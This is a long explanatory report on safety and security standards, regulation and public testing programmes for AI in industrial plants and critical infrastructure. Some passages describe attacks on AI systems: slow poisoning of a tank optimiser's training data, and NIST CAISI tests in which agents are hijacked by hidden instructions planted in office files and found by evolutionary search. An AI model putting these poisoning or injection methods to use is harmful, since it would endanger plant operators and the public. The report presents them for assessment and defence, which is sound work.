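Writing the argument down makes its weakest step easy to find. Under the formula for failure-free testing, the company would need 15 years without a failure, rather than one, to support a figure of once in 5 years with 95% confidence. The company could instead program the PLC to reject any pressure setpoint above a fixed value. The argument would then depend much less on how the AI behaves, though the company would still have to consider other causes of high pressure, such as the outlet valve closing.

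The standard criticism of safety cases is that the people who write them look for supporting evidence. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made this argument in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and recommended that analysts try to show how a system could be unsafe.

The best-known example of a flawed safety case is the one for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod. One of these aircraft, XV230, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the work as paperwork.

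AI makes this bias easier to fall into, because the team that trains a model often also chooses the test data and decides which errors matter, and a high average score can look like strong evidence. The company could reduce the problem by having a separate team try to refute the argument, and by writing down before each test which result would make it withdraw the claim. Safety cases are still useful, because anyone who checks the numbers in the written argument can find the gap in the tank example, which a checklist could hide completely.

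### What a certificate covers

Outside companies such as exida and the various TÜV organisations issue certificates under IEC 61508. The ABB controller with the ban on loops has a TÜV SÜD certificate covering both IEC 61508 and IEC 61511, and ABB's manual allows programs for functions up to SIL 3. The controller is conventional and contains no AI. If a plant connects an AI optimiser to it, the certificate remains valid but doesn't cover the optimiser.

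Even the controller's certificate doesn't give the plant a SIL 3 function, because a SIL applies to the whole chain from sensor to valve. Suppose the sensor fails 0.2% of the time when needed, the controller 0.01% and the valve 0.9%:

0.002 + 0.0001 + 0.009 = 0.0111

The complete function only reaches SIL 1, although the controller alone is good enough for SIL 3.

The same care applies to products sold with both AI and a certificate, because the certificate could cover only the conventional parts. A robot might use a neural network to plan its movements while a simple certified circuit limits its speed. A train might use AI to look for obstacles while conventional equipment enforces the signals. This can be a sound design, and it works on the same principle as run-time assurance, but the certificate would not show how well the AI plans movements or detects obstacles.

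A buyer can learn more by asking whether the AI can prevent or delay the safe action. Suppose a camera system stops a press whenever a certified distance sensor detects something too close. If the AI can only trigger additional stops, the sensor's protection stays intact. If it can also cancel a stop because it has identified the object as a harmless piece of metal, it is part of the safety function at usage level A1, and a certificate for the distance sensor alone would not cover that decision.

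The certificate should name the safety function, the level to which it is certified and the exact software version. If the supplier later retrains a model that can cancel a stop, the buyer needs to know whether the assessor has examined the new version.

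## Cybersecurity standards and legal requirements

A functional safety certificate shows how reliably a protective system acts, but that reliability means little if an intruder can rewrite the system's program. Plants therefore also need security standards, most of which are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

### The nine agencies' guidance

The guidance that CISA and eight partner agencies published on 3 December 2025 is the closest thing to an international rulebook for AI in operational technology (OT). Its four principles are to understand AI, consider whether it suits the plant, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely.

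The second principle is that operators should check whether an established technology would do the job before they consider AI. For the hilltop tank, a timer that fills it at night might achieve most of the electricity saving, and an engineer could check the timer in an afternoon.

If the operator still wants to use AI, the agencies ask for an inventory of every AI component and everything that relies on one. Operators should log inputs and outputs and agree in advance what the model's developer, the equipment supplier and the installer are each responsible for. They should also protect network diagrams and control logic, which stay useful to an attacker for years. Flow and pressure readings usually lose their value quickly, but a model trained on them can retain some of the information for much longer.

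Operators can't see inside the products they buy, so the agencies want them to demand certain things from vendors by contract:

- details of every AI feature, and where the models are hosted
- a software bill of materials, which is a list of the components in a product
- a policy on whether the vendor may train models on the plant's data
- a warning if the vendor finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take an inappropriate action

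The warning covers more than ordinary disclosure of security flaws. A model may recommend closing the wrong valve without having any flaw that an attacker could use, so a vendor that reports only security flaws would have no reason to report the problem.

The guidance is voluntary and does not change existing legal duties, so an operator whose supplier refuses these terms can only keep negotiating or buy elsewhere. A large oil company can probably get them, but a town waterworks with two engineers may not.

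The agencies also acknowledge that international AI standards are broadly aimed at office IT. They name three documents from ETSI, a European standards body, as the leading ones, and tell operators to judge how far such standards apply to a plant. They consider it an open question whether tools that explain a model's decisions are good enough for OT.

### Zones, conduits and security levels

The main security standard written for industrial plants is IEC 62443, a series with separate parts for operators, installers and suppliers. Its central idea is to divide a plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs, and to connect them through controlled communication paths called conduits.

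At the water works, the office computers, the pump controls and the chlorine shut-off would each have their own zone. An AI optimiser that chooses the tank's setpoint could have another. One conduit would bring it level and flow readings, and a second would carry only the setpoint to the PLC. No conduit would connect it to the chlorine system. If an intruder took over the optimiser, the firewall on the second conduit would block everything except a new setpoint, and the PLC's limits would reject an extreme one.

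The operator then gives each zone a target security level, which describes the attacker it should withstand.

| Security level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Someone who causes a breach by accident or carelessness |
| 2 | A deliberate attacker with simple methods, few resources and general skills |
| 3 | A deliberate attacker with sophisticated methods, moderate resources and knowledge of control systems |
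| 4 | As level 3, but with extensive resources and strong motivation |

These levels resemble safety integrity levels but have no failure rate attached. They also depend on the assumption that knowledge of control systems is scarce, and AI is weakening that assumption. In Booz Allen's laboratory, AI models combined work that used to take several specialists days. A plant that chose level 2 because it expected no specialist attackers should probably reconsider that choice.

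IEC 62443 distinguishes the security level a zone needs, the level a product is capable of, and the level the plant achieves. If the optimiser's zone needs level 2 and the product is certified for it, the zone can still fall short. For example, if five operators share one password, they can't be identified individually, so the zone doesn't achieve level 2 for user identification. The standard sets levels separately for seven subjects, including user identification, data integrity, restricted data flow and availability, so a zone can be strong in one and weak in another.

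### What a security certificate covers

Under IEC 62443, an outside assessor can certify a supplier's development process, a single component or a complete system. The best-known scheme is ISASecure, and the TÜV organisations and exida also issue certificates. The table shows how the component and development requirements apply to the tank optimiser.

| Subject | What the assessor checks | What can still go wrong |
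|---|---|---|
| Access | Accounts, permissions and logs | An authorised engineer sets unsafe limits |
| Updates | The product rejects a file that somebody has altered | The supplier trained the model on poisoned data before signing it |
| Inputs | The product checks the format and content of readings | A false but plausible reading |
| Failure | Outputs go to a predetermined state if the product can't operate normally | The model runs normally and chooses a bad setpoint |
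| Maintenance | The supplier has a process for fixing security flaws | A retrained model is less accurate than the old one |

The input check shows the limit most clearly. The optimiser should reject a level of −40 metres, or a word in place of a number. But the falsified level reading described earlier, one metre too low, has the right format and is within the normal range, so a basic check accepts it.

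It is less clear whether the standard omits training data. It requires suppliers to analyse the threats to their product, and a careful supplier would include tampering with training records. But the requirements for development and components date from 2018 and 2019 and don't mention machine learning, so two assessors could reasonably ask for different things. A buyer can ask whether the threat analysis covers the training data, the model file and the retraining process. The buyer should also ask which model version the assessor examined, as with a functional safety certificate.

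An IEC 62443 certificate still has value, because most known attacks on plants have used default passwords and exposed controllers, which the standard addresses.

### ETSI's baseline for AI

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* fills part of the gap. ETSI published it in 2025 as a technical specification based on a British government code of practice, and has since made it a European Standard. Its 13 principles cover an AI system's life cycle from design to disposal.

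Several requirements deal with the model itself. Developers have to test a model's security before release and treat a major update as a new version that needs testing again. They also have to document where training data came from. For any model they share, they have to publish a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Operators have to log what the system does, and ETSI recommends that they check the logs for drift and signs of poisoning.

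For the tank optimiser, these rules would give the operator a record of the training data and a reason to notice that the recommended level had risen gradually over 30 weeks. They wouldn't prevent the slow poisoning attack described earlier unless someone also checked each new model against trusted records.

ETSI wrote its security baseline for AI in general, so the baseline has no rules for how fast a controller must respond, what state a pump should fail to, or how to test a model on a process that can't stop. A plant needs it alongside IEC 62443. Neither specifies whether a level such as 4.6 metres is safe, so the plant's engineers have to decide that.

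### NIST's drafts

Sheh and Stanley (2026) announced in *Concept Note* on 7 April that NIST is developing a profile for trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. A profile applies NIST's general AI Risk Management Framework to one field. This one would help operators turn the goal of "trustworthy" AI into requirements that a developer can act on.

The note's examples are closer to plant engineering than most AI guidance is. They include monitoring software that detects when conditions leave the range engineers have verified, robots with simple fail-safe controllers, and optimisers that degrade gradually and alert a supervisor. The note also calls for deterministic behaviour, meaning the same output for the same input.

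The note is only a plan for the profile, and no draft of the profile is widely known. On its *Concept Note* page, NIST invites operators and suppliers to join a mailing list and comment.

NIST has moved faster in updating its guide to OT security. It asked for suggestions in January in its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) and released a draft of the guide, SP 800-82 revision 4, on 21 September. The draft reorganises the guide around NIST's general cybersecurity framework and adds advice on zero trust, an approach that checks every connection instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. Zero trust suits AI products, which often need connections that the plant's designers didn't plan for. But NIST doesn't mention AI in its summary of the changes.

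A separate Cyber AI Profile covers the security of organisations that adopt AI but does not focus on industrial plants. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) reports more than 1,400 comments on the December 2025 preliminary draft. A final version could therefore differ considerably from the draft.

On 9 December, NIST (2026) also released a draft of its general framework, the *SI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, for public comment. The critical-infrastructure profile was planned as an application of version 1.0, so it may need changes before anyone has used it. The framework and the profile are voluntary, like NIST's November draft on attacks, and an operator who signs a contract this winter will have to rely mainly on the nine agencies' guidance and IEC 62443.

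### The EU's AI Act and its new dates

The European Union has made some requirements law with the AI Act of 2024. The heaviest apply to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. An industrial system can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift, or of critical infrastructure. The infrastructure category covers road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

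Most cases therefore depend on the term "safety component", which the EU narrowed in July 2026. According to recital 7 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended only for user assistance, automation, efficiency or "performance optimisation" don't count. The table applies this definition to a waterworks.

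| AI system | Intended purpose | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Model that closes the chlorine valve when it detects a leak | Protecting people | Yes |
| Assistant that answers questions from manuals | User assistance | Probably not |
| Software that looks for intruders on the network | Cybersecurity only | No |
| Optimiser that chooses the tank's level | Saving electricity | Probably not |

The optimiser is hard to classify. ISO/IEC TR 5469 counts such software as able to affect safety, but under the amended Act the provider decides the intended purpose and can truthfully give it as saving electricity, which may avoid a high-risk label. The 2024 definition also covered components whose failure would endanger people, so lawyers will probably argue about optimisers whose mistakes are dangerous. The absence of a high-risk label is not evidence that a system is harmless.

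The amendment also postponed the duties for high-risk AI. It was published in the Official Journal on 24 July as Regulation 2026/1744 and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The National Law Review reports that duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

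The duties are mostly the same. Providers have to manage risks, control the quality of training data, write technical documentation, build in automatic logs and human oversight, and reach suitable levels of accuracy and security. The Act names data poisoning and inputs designed to deceive a model among the threats they have to address, and an IEC 62443 certificate can leave these out. In Data Governance Signal's *AGLedger founder argues AI Act Omnibus delayed Article 12 logging duty*, Michael Cooper advises companies to use the delay to prepare, because the logging requirements haven't changed. Cooper founded AGLedger and may stand to gain from this advice, but it is sensible for a plant, because adding logs to a controller after installation can mean waiting for the next shutdown.

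A provider of AI for critical infrastructure assesses its own system, without an outside body. The operator's duties include assigning competent people to oversee the system and keeping its logs for at least six months. Companies originally also had to ensure that staff understood AI well enough, but the amendment softened this training duty, and they now have to take measures to support that understanding.

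### Machinery and the Cyber Resilience Act

The amendment changes the Machinery Regulation as well as the AI Act. Machine makers will now meet AI requirements through the Machinery Regulation, as makers of cars and aircraft already do through their own laws. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that disagreement over the list of product laws covered by the AI Act delayed a deal expected in April.

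For products handled this way, the European Parliament and Council expect each sector's law to adopt "in due course" requirements that match the AI Act's, so the timing for machines is somewhat uncertain. The National Law Review still lists machinery among the regulated products affected by the delay. A manufacturer might therefore plan for August 2028 but should watch for changes to the Machinery Regulation.

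That regulation replaces a directive from 2006 and applies from 20 January 2027, whatever happens to the AI rules. It requires safety-related controls to withstand foreseeable malicious attacks, which the old directive didn't. It also requires an outside body to assess any safety component with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning".

This phrase plainly covers a model that keeps learning at the customer's site, but it isn't clear whether it covers one that the manufacturer trained once and then froze. Machine learning produced the frozen model's behaviour, but that behaviour doesn't evolve in use. Excluding frozen models would leave out most of the AI that a cautious engineer would put in a safety function, while including them would mean that "self-evolving" adds little to "machine learning".

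The Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of nearly all products with software and a data connection, including PLCs, sensors and cameras. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report a flaw that attackers are using within 24 hours of learning about it. From 11 December 2027, they must also design products securely, handle flaws properly and provide security updates, usually for at least five years.

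The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act are linked to avoid duplicate work. A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's security requirements, but only those that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers. If the declaration covers passwords and updates but not poisoned training data, the AI Act's requirement on data poisoning would remain unmet.

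### An AI safety camera on a press

A manufacturer plans to launch an AI camera in March 2027. The camera monitors a metal press and stops it when a hand comes near. It connects to the factory's network and is sold separately from the press.

A camera on a regulated press has a safety function if its purpose is to prevent injuries. Being part of the press is not enough, so the same camera sold to count finished parts would not have a safety function.

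The manufacturer must next find out who has to assess the camera. The Machinery Regulation requires an outside body if the model keeps learning in the factory. A camera whose model is frozen and doesn't count as self-evolving still belongs to another listed group, devices that detect people. Manufacturers can assess these themselves only if they apply official European standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Unless such a standard for AI that recognises hands appears before March, the camera will need an outside assessor either way, so the argument over "self-evolving" matters less for this product than for others.

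The assessor will want evidence that the camera detects hands that are gloved, poorly lit or partly hidden by metal, as in the functional safety assessment described earlier. The assessor will also ask how the camera responds to an attack. If someone cuts the network cable or floods the camera with traffic, the press should stop.

The Machinery Regulation requires the camera to be able to record data about its safety decisions and keep them for a year, and to keep a record of safety software versions for five years. At 30 images a second, a camera makes about 950 million decisions a year. The manufacturer will probably want to record the stops, the faults and a few seconds of images around each one. It should agree this with the assessor before deciding how much memory to install.

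| Date | Law | What changes for the camera |
|---|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act | The maker has to report flaws that attackers are using |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation | The camera needs a safety assessment and a CE mark before sale |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act | Newly sold cameras need secure design and security updates |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act's date for regulated products | AI requirements may follow through the Machinery Regulation |

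The December 2027 date for critical infrastructure doesn't apply, because a press shop isn't on that list.

Suppose that a year after launch, an attacker uses a flaw in the camera's login page to switch off detection. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the manufacturer has 24 hours to send a first warning and 72 hours to send a fuller report. If workers instead find that the camera misses hands in a certain striped glove, these deadlines probably don't apply, because there was no attack. Product safety law still requires the manufacturer to correct the dangerous product and inform the authorities.

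The obvious correction is to retrain the model with pictures of striped gloves. The new version may need another assessment, since the assessor approved the old one. If the factory retrains the camera itself and the manufacturer hadn't planned for this, the change could count as a substantial modification. The factory would then take on a manufacturer's legal duties for the modified camera.

The amendment may make real trials easier by extending the AI Act's rules on testing in real conditions to more products and letting member states create similar schemes for products regulated under sector-specific law. A press shop could then test the camera alongside a conventional light curtain, which stops the press when something breaks a beam, so that no one would be injured if the camera missed a hand.

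### The argument over the delay

The official reason for the delay is that the supporting standards weren't ready, and neither were the national bodies that supervise providers and approve assessors. Without a standard, a provider has to guess what a "suitable" level of accuracy is for a chlorine valve, and may have to redo the work when the standard is published. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) describes the changes as helping companies while keeping the law's main provisions.

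This argument has some merit. A rule that nobody knows how to meet can produce a lot of paperwork without making a plant safer, and assessors can't check products consistently until they agree on what to look for.

The main argument against the delay is that plants are installing AI now. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. A water company that installs an AI leak detector in November 2027 and keeps it for 15 years could run it until 2042 without the Act's requirements ever applying. An office program would probably have been replaced several times by then. The 16-month delay therefore matters more in plants than elsewhere, and it gives suppliers a reason to sell before the deadline.

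Others make the opposite complaint, that the delay changes too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act over-regulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, that the changes are mostly cosmetic, and that the EU has only gained time. This complaint rests on a point that supporters of strict rules could also accept, that a later date doesn't make an unclear requirement clearer.

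The timetable for approving assessors may also delay certification. Bodies approved under existing product laws can assess high-risk AI, under certain conditions, until late January 2028, 18 months after the amendment took effect. The duties for AI in regulated products begin about six months later. The assessment bodies can apply for full approval at any time, but if many apply late, manufacturers could face a queue just as they need certificates.

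For the press camera, the delay reduces protection only slightly because the Machinery Regulation will apply from January 2027 anyway. No comparable safety law covers the water company's leak detector if the supplier sells it as stand-alone software. A shorter delay for critical infrastructure, or a time limit on the exemption for installed systems, would have dealt with this gap better than a general postponement.

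### Binding rules in the United States

The US has no general law like the AI Act, but power companies and nuclear plants have had binding security rules for years, and these rules apply to AI even though they don't mention it.

For the electricity sector, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes critical infrastructure protection standards, which federal regulators approve and enforce. Fines can exceed $1 million a day per violation. The standards focus on equipment whose loss or misuse would affect the high-voltage grid within 15 minutes. An AI system that adjusts a large power station's output every five minutes could meet this criterion, but one that forecasts next week's demand usually would not.

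If the AI is covered, its owner has to control access, keep it behind a protected network boundary, manage the risks from suppliers, keep a record of the installed software and approve changes to that software. The standards were written for software that changes with each release, and it isn't clear whether a model that retrains every night counts as changed software each time. If it does, every retraining needs approval, which makes daily retraining hardly practical. If it doesn't, the part of the system most likely to change its behaviour can change without approval.

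Nuclear plants face stricter rules. A 2009 Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulation requires "high assurance" that computers used for safety, security and emergency response are protected against cyberattacks. A separate rule lets plants make some changes without prior NRC approval, but not changes that could make important equipment fail with a result nobody has analysed before. This test is hard to meet for a neural network in a safety function, because the plant's owner would have to show that no such failure is possible. It would be much easier to meet for maintenance software that only reads data. The NRC has been rewriting its regulations under a presidential order of May 2025, so these details may change.

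The water sector has much weaker rules. Federal law requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including risks to their electronic systems, and to prepare an emergency plan, but it doesn't prescribe particular security controls. The Environmental Protection Agency tried to add cybersecurity to routine inspections in 2023 but withdrew the plan after several states and water associations sued. The 2026 attacks that caused flooding and loss of pressure were on water systems, which have the fewest binding requirements of the three sectors, but this alone doesn't show that stricter rules would have stopped the attacks.

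### China's rules

China regulates the networks of critical infrastructure operators more heavily than the AI models they use. The Cybersecurity Law and a 2021 regulation on critical information infrastructure cover sectors such as energy, water and transport. Operators must assess their security at least once a year, check the backgrounds of key staff, and submit purchases that could affect national security for government review. American water companies have none of these duties. Under the purchasing rule, an imported AI controller could face government review before anyone tests whether it works.

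China's rules on generative AI, in force since 2023, apply to services offered to the public, so they generally don't cover a model that a factory uses internally. An amendment that took effect in January 2026 added AI to the Cybersecurity Law for the first time, but it sets general goals, such as supporting research and improving risk monitoring. It sets no accuracy or testing requirements for AI in a plant.

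The strongest restriction on industrial AI comes from a Chinese technical standard that predates current AI models. China grades networks from 1 to 5 by the damage an attack could cause. At grade 3 and above, the standard calls for one-way isolation between industrial control systems and a company's other networks. As with a data diode, an AI in the head office could read a tank's level but couldn't send a setpoint back, so closed-loop AI would have to run inside the control network.

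## Public research and testing programmes

A waterworks with two engineers can't build a testbed, and a small manufacturer can't crash a production line to see how its AI responds. Public programmes supply some of the equipment and expertise they lack. Most also aim to get more companies to use AI. The table compares the main programmes in the US, Europe, the UK and Singapore.

| Programme | Who pays | Who runs it | Who can take part | What it builds or tests |
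|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI centres (US) | NIST, $20 million | MITRE, a non-profit | Partners from industry and universities | Drone production, AI agents for cyber defence |
| AI for Resilient Manufacturing Institute (US, planned) | NIST, up to $70 million over five years, and at least as much from others | The winner of a competition | The winner's partners | AI for factories and supply chains |
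| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US) | The Commerce Department, $11 million in 2026 | NIST, with growing White House control | AI developers, by agreement | AI models and agents |
| Energy Department laboratories (US) | Mainly the Energy Department | Contractors | Utilities, manufacturers and researchers, by agreement | Grid equipment and controllers |
| AI-MATTERS (EU) | The EU and member states, about €60 million | Research institutes in eight countries | Companies with a nearly finished product | AI and robots for factories |
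| Regulatory sandboxes (EU) | Mainly national governments | National authorities | Companies that an authority accepts | AI systems, under supervision |
| Safeguarded AI (UK) | The British government, £59 million | ARIA, a research funder | Teams that win funding | Tools for mathematical proofs |
| iTrust (Singapore) | Mainly government grants | A university | Researchers who apply | Water and power testbeds |

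### The centres that MITRE runs for NIST

In December 2025, NIST committed $20 million to two centres, one for manufacturing productivity and one for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. MITRE operates both, along with other research centres for the US government. MITRE (2025) planned to use its AI laboratory, its computing facilities and its public security tools, including Caldera, which imitates an intruder's actions on a network. Neither organisation explained at the launch how a plant owner could join.

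NIST told Cybersecurity Dive that it would concentrate on joint development and pilot tests, but it did not name any projects until August 2026. NIST says the projects support the Genesis Mission, a White House programme that aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science and engineering within ten years. Each project is a two-year "sprint" intended to produce something industry can use.

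The manufacturing centre will work on drones for civilian and military use, and aims to use AI to increase production capacity tenfold in two years. A factory that makes 100 drones a month would have to reach 1,000, growing by about 10% a month. NIST hasn't given the starting figure or said how it will count faulty drones. If the defect rate rose from 1% to 3%, the factory could meet the target while producing 30 defective drones a month instead of one. It could also meet much of the target by buying more machines and adding a night shift. To measure AI's contribution, the centre would need to compare the production line with a similar one that expanded without AI, and count defects, injuries and stoppages on both.

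The other centre will develop AI agents that detect cyberattacks and repair the damage at very high speed in power grids, telecommunications, water treatment, finance and healthcare. Speed is useful because attacks can also be fast, and the fastest AI attack in Booz Allen's laboratory took 16 minutes. But an immediate response leaves no time for a person to notice a false alarm. The pump detector described earlier would raise about 288 false alarms a day across 200 pumps, and an agent that immediately isolated a pump after each one would do more damage than most intruders. Even if a second check rejected 99% of the false alarms, the agent would still disconnect about three healthy pumps a day. A useful test would therefore report the number of wrong disconnections alongside the response time, separately for each sector, because blocking a bank login by mistake does less harm than cutting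 off a pump.

In CyberScoop's *NIST, MITRE announce $20 million research effort on AI cybersecurity*, Brian Abe of MITRE says the goal is an exponential impact on manufacturing and infrastructure security within three years. Nobody can check whether the centres have met this goal until they define the impact and how they will measure it.

### The manufacturing institute that hasn't opened

NIST began a competition for an AI for Resilient Manufacturing Institute in July 2024 and expected to make the award around 15 April 2025. In December 2025 it was still promising an announcement in the coming months. In June 2026, *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) listed the institute as one that NIST would support "once announced". No award since then is widely known.

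The institute may still go ahead despite the delay, but NIST reserves the right to make no award, according to its *AI for Resilient Manufacturing Institute Competition FAQ*. The winner would get up to $70 million over five years and would have to raise at least as much from non-federal sources, in cash or in kind. With full federal funding, the combined total would average at least $28 million a year. Universities, non-profits, state and local governments and American-controlled companies could apply, but foreign organisations couldn't. The institute would develop technology that already works in a laboratory until it is close to commercial use.

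NIST leaves the research priorities to the applicants, so the companies that provide the other half of the money would have a lot of influence over what the institute tests. A company about to buy factory AI has much more reason to pay for a study of how it fails than a company that sells it, so the mix of members would matter more than the size of the budget.

The institute would join Manufacturing USA, a network of 17 institutes, only one of which the Commerce Department sponsors. NIST's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives an idea of the results to expect. The network had more than 2,900 member organisations and met 85% of its key technical objectives. The carmaker Stellantis adopted a robotic 3D inspection system that one institute developed, and its use is now spreading to seven more parts across 12 plants. NIST's summary describes better resolution and shorter cycle times, but gives no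 rate of missed defects. The figures are also old, because the report, published in March 2026, covers the year to September 2023.

### The centre that tests AI models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the part of NIST that tests leading AI models. It began as the AI Safety Institute, and the government renamed it again this autumn, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST (2026) lists tests of general ability and of dangerous skills in hacking, chemistry and biology, as well as tests of models from China.

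The tests most relevant to industrial plants measure whether AI agents follow hidden instructions. CAISI built an imitation of Google's office software and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. Another program searches for attacks with an evolutionary method, repeatedly varying the more successful attempts. CAISI found that security benchmarks often overestimate how well models withstand an attacker who adapts. This matters for plants whose agents read email and repair tickets. However, the imitation office contains no PLC, so the tests can't show what a hijacked agent would do to equipment such as pumps.

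NIST's Information Technology Laboratory handles factories and infrastructure. NIST's *Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology Minutes* (2026) record that the laboratory leads the manufacturing and cybersecurity pilots, while CAISI looks at sectors where adoption is at an earlier stage, such as healthcare. In March the pilots were still being designed.

CAISI can test models before release because their developers agree to it. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Under such agreements, developers can give CAISI early access and waive the terms of service that would normally forbid attacks on their models. CAISI and the developers share the results confidentially, so a waterworks that uses one of these models may never learn what the testers found. CAISI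 also chairs a task force that includes the NSA, the Energy Department and other agencies and passes its findings to national security officials.

The centre's budget is small for this work. It was $11 million in 2026, and the administration requested $28 million for 2027. In the same request, the administration proposed ending the $175 million Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which helps small manufacturers adopt new technology, but a draft House budget would keep it.

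CAISI is becoming less independent of the people who promote AI, although it doesn't sell AI itself. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported in October that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to its science and cyber directors. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

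The last claim may be too strong. NIST's list of the centre's latest work includes an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in mid-August, and draft guidance open for comment until February. But guidance isn't a test result, and an American official risks very little by criticising a Chinese model. According to Gates and Szakal, the extra money for 2027 would help spread American AI around the world and secure its dominance over foreign competitors. An agency with that goal faces an awkward choice when it finds a serious fault in an American model, however careful its testers are.

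### The Energy Department's laboratories

The US Energy Department owns laboratories with equipment that few other testers can match. Idaho National Laboratory has its own transmission lines and substations, so researchers can attack or break parts of a power grid without cutting off any customers.

Its best-known experiment was Aurora, in 2007. Researchers opened and closed the breakers of a large diesel generator out of step with the grid, and the machine shook apart within minutes. No AI was involved, but the test showed that commands alone could wreck heavy equipment, which many engineers had doubted. A simulation would have been less convincing because critics could have questioned its accuracy.

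Under a programme called CyTRICS, the department also has laboratories search for security flaws in products that manufacturers submit voluntarily. The manufacturer gets the details and can fix the flaw before attackers hear of it. The public usually doesn't find out how many products did badly. The same approach could work for AI controllers, but the makers of the worst products are probably the least willing to take part.

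The laboratories don't sell control systems, but the department that owns them does promote AI. It is a main partner in the Genesis Mission and pays for some of its research. Penn State's *Researchers building manufacturing AI that can explain reasoning to engineers* describes one such project. The team is combining a neural network with a map of engineering rules so that the system can give a reason when it flags a problem. If it reports a failing bearing, for example, it might cite the rule that links high temperature with poor lubrication. Engineers would like such reasons, but a convincing explanation can also make a wrong recommendation easier to accept. A good trial would include some wrong recommendations and check whether engineers reject more of them with the explanations or without.

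### A press camera in a European test facility

The EU and its member states launched testing and experimentation facilities in 2023, with more than €220 million in funding over five years. AI-MATTERS, the facility for manufacturing, is a network of research institutes that the French institute CEA coordinates. Energy is only one of the subjects of the facility for smart cities, but a separate research project, EnerTEF, is developing test services for the energy sector.

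Suppose the manufacturer of the AI press camera described earlier applies to AI-MATTERS to find out how often the camera misses a hand. The facility checks that the product is more than a laboratory prototype and finds a site with a suitable press. The two sides then agree on a price, with public money covering part of the cost if the manufacturer is a small company. The contract should specify the exact software version, who owns the images, who may see the report and whether the facility can publish anything.

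The engineers then move an artificial hand towards the press 3,000 times, 250 times in each of 12 kinds of glove. If the camera never misses, the formula for failure-free tests gives these limits at 95% confidence:

all gloves together: 3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1% missed

each kind of glove: 3 ÷ 250 = 1.2% missed

If a worker's hand came too close 20 times a day, a miss rate of 0.1% would mean one missed hand every 50 days on average. The camera might be much better than that, but a test of 3,000 approaches is too small to show it. The limits also apply only to the lighting, speeds and gloves used in the test. The manufacturer helped choose those conditions and may have overlooked others, such as striped gloves.

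The report would list the software version, the conditions, the camera's misses and the time the press took to stop. It isn't a certificate and has no legal force by itself, so it doesn't allow the camera to go on sale. The manufacturer can add it to the technical file that the Machinery Regulation requires, and the outside body assessing the camera then decides how far to rely on it. That body will probably give the report more weight if the laboratory is accredited for this kind of test. The manufacturer should also show the assessor the test plan before testing begins, since a glove missing from the plan is much cheaper to add at that stage.

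The assessor should ask how many times the manufacturer had the camera tested. A manufacturer could fail twice, retrain the model on the gloves that caused the failures, pass on the third attempt and submit only the last report. The same problem arises when a researcher publishes only the best of many runs.

The facility is independent in that it doesn't make cameras, but it needs customers, and it will need them more when the first five years of public funding end. Like any paid tester, it could lose business to a more lenient laboratory if it became known for harsh reports.

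### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox has more legal weight. Under this AI Act scheme, a national authority supervises a company while it develops and tests an AI system, usually before the system goes on sale. At the end, the authority writes an exit report. Market authorities and assessment bodies must take the report "positively into account" and use it to speed up their own checks to a reasonable extent. The company still has to go through the normal assessment.

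The company remains liable if the test injures someone, but the authority won't fine it for breaking the Act if it follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. Small companies can generally take part for free. The exit report becomes public only if both the company and the authority agree.

The original Act gave every member state until August 2026 to set up at least one sandbox, but an amendment that the European Parliament and Council adopted in July allows more time. Spain started early with a pilot that accepted 12 high-risk systems in 2025, in fields including critical infrastructure and machinery. The Commission's proposal for the amendment included an additional sandbox at EU level from 2028. The law firm CMS expected this to be most useful in sectors such as energy and advanced manufacturing, where a full assessment could otherwise delay a new product.

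The press camera may benefit less than other products, because it isn't yet clear how much an exit report under the AI Act will count under the Machinery Regulation. A company that sells AI for controlling a water network has a clearer reason to apply.

### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research for the British government, set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme that aimed to develop AI for critical systems that would back its proposals with mathematical proofs. For a power grid, engineers would use AI to write a model of the grid and a precise statement of what must never happen, such as an overloaded line. The AI would then propose a way to control the grid, with a proof that it avoids overloads in the model. A much simpler program would check the proof, so nobody would have to trust the AI that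 wrote it.

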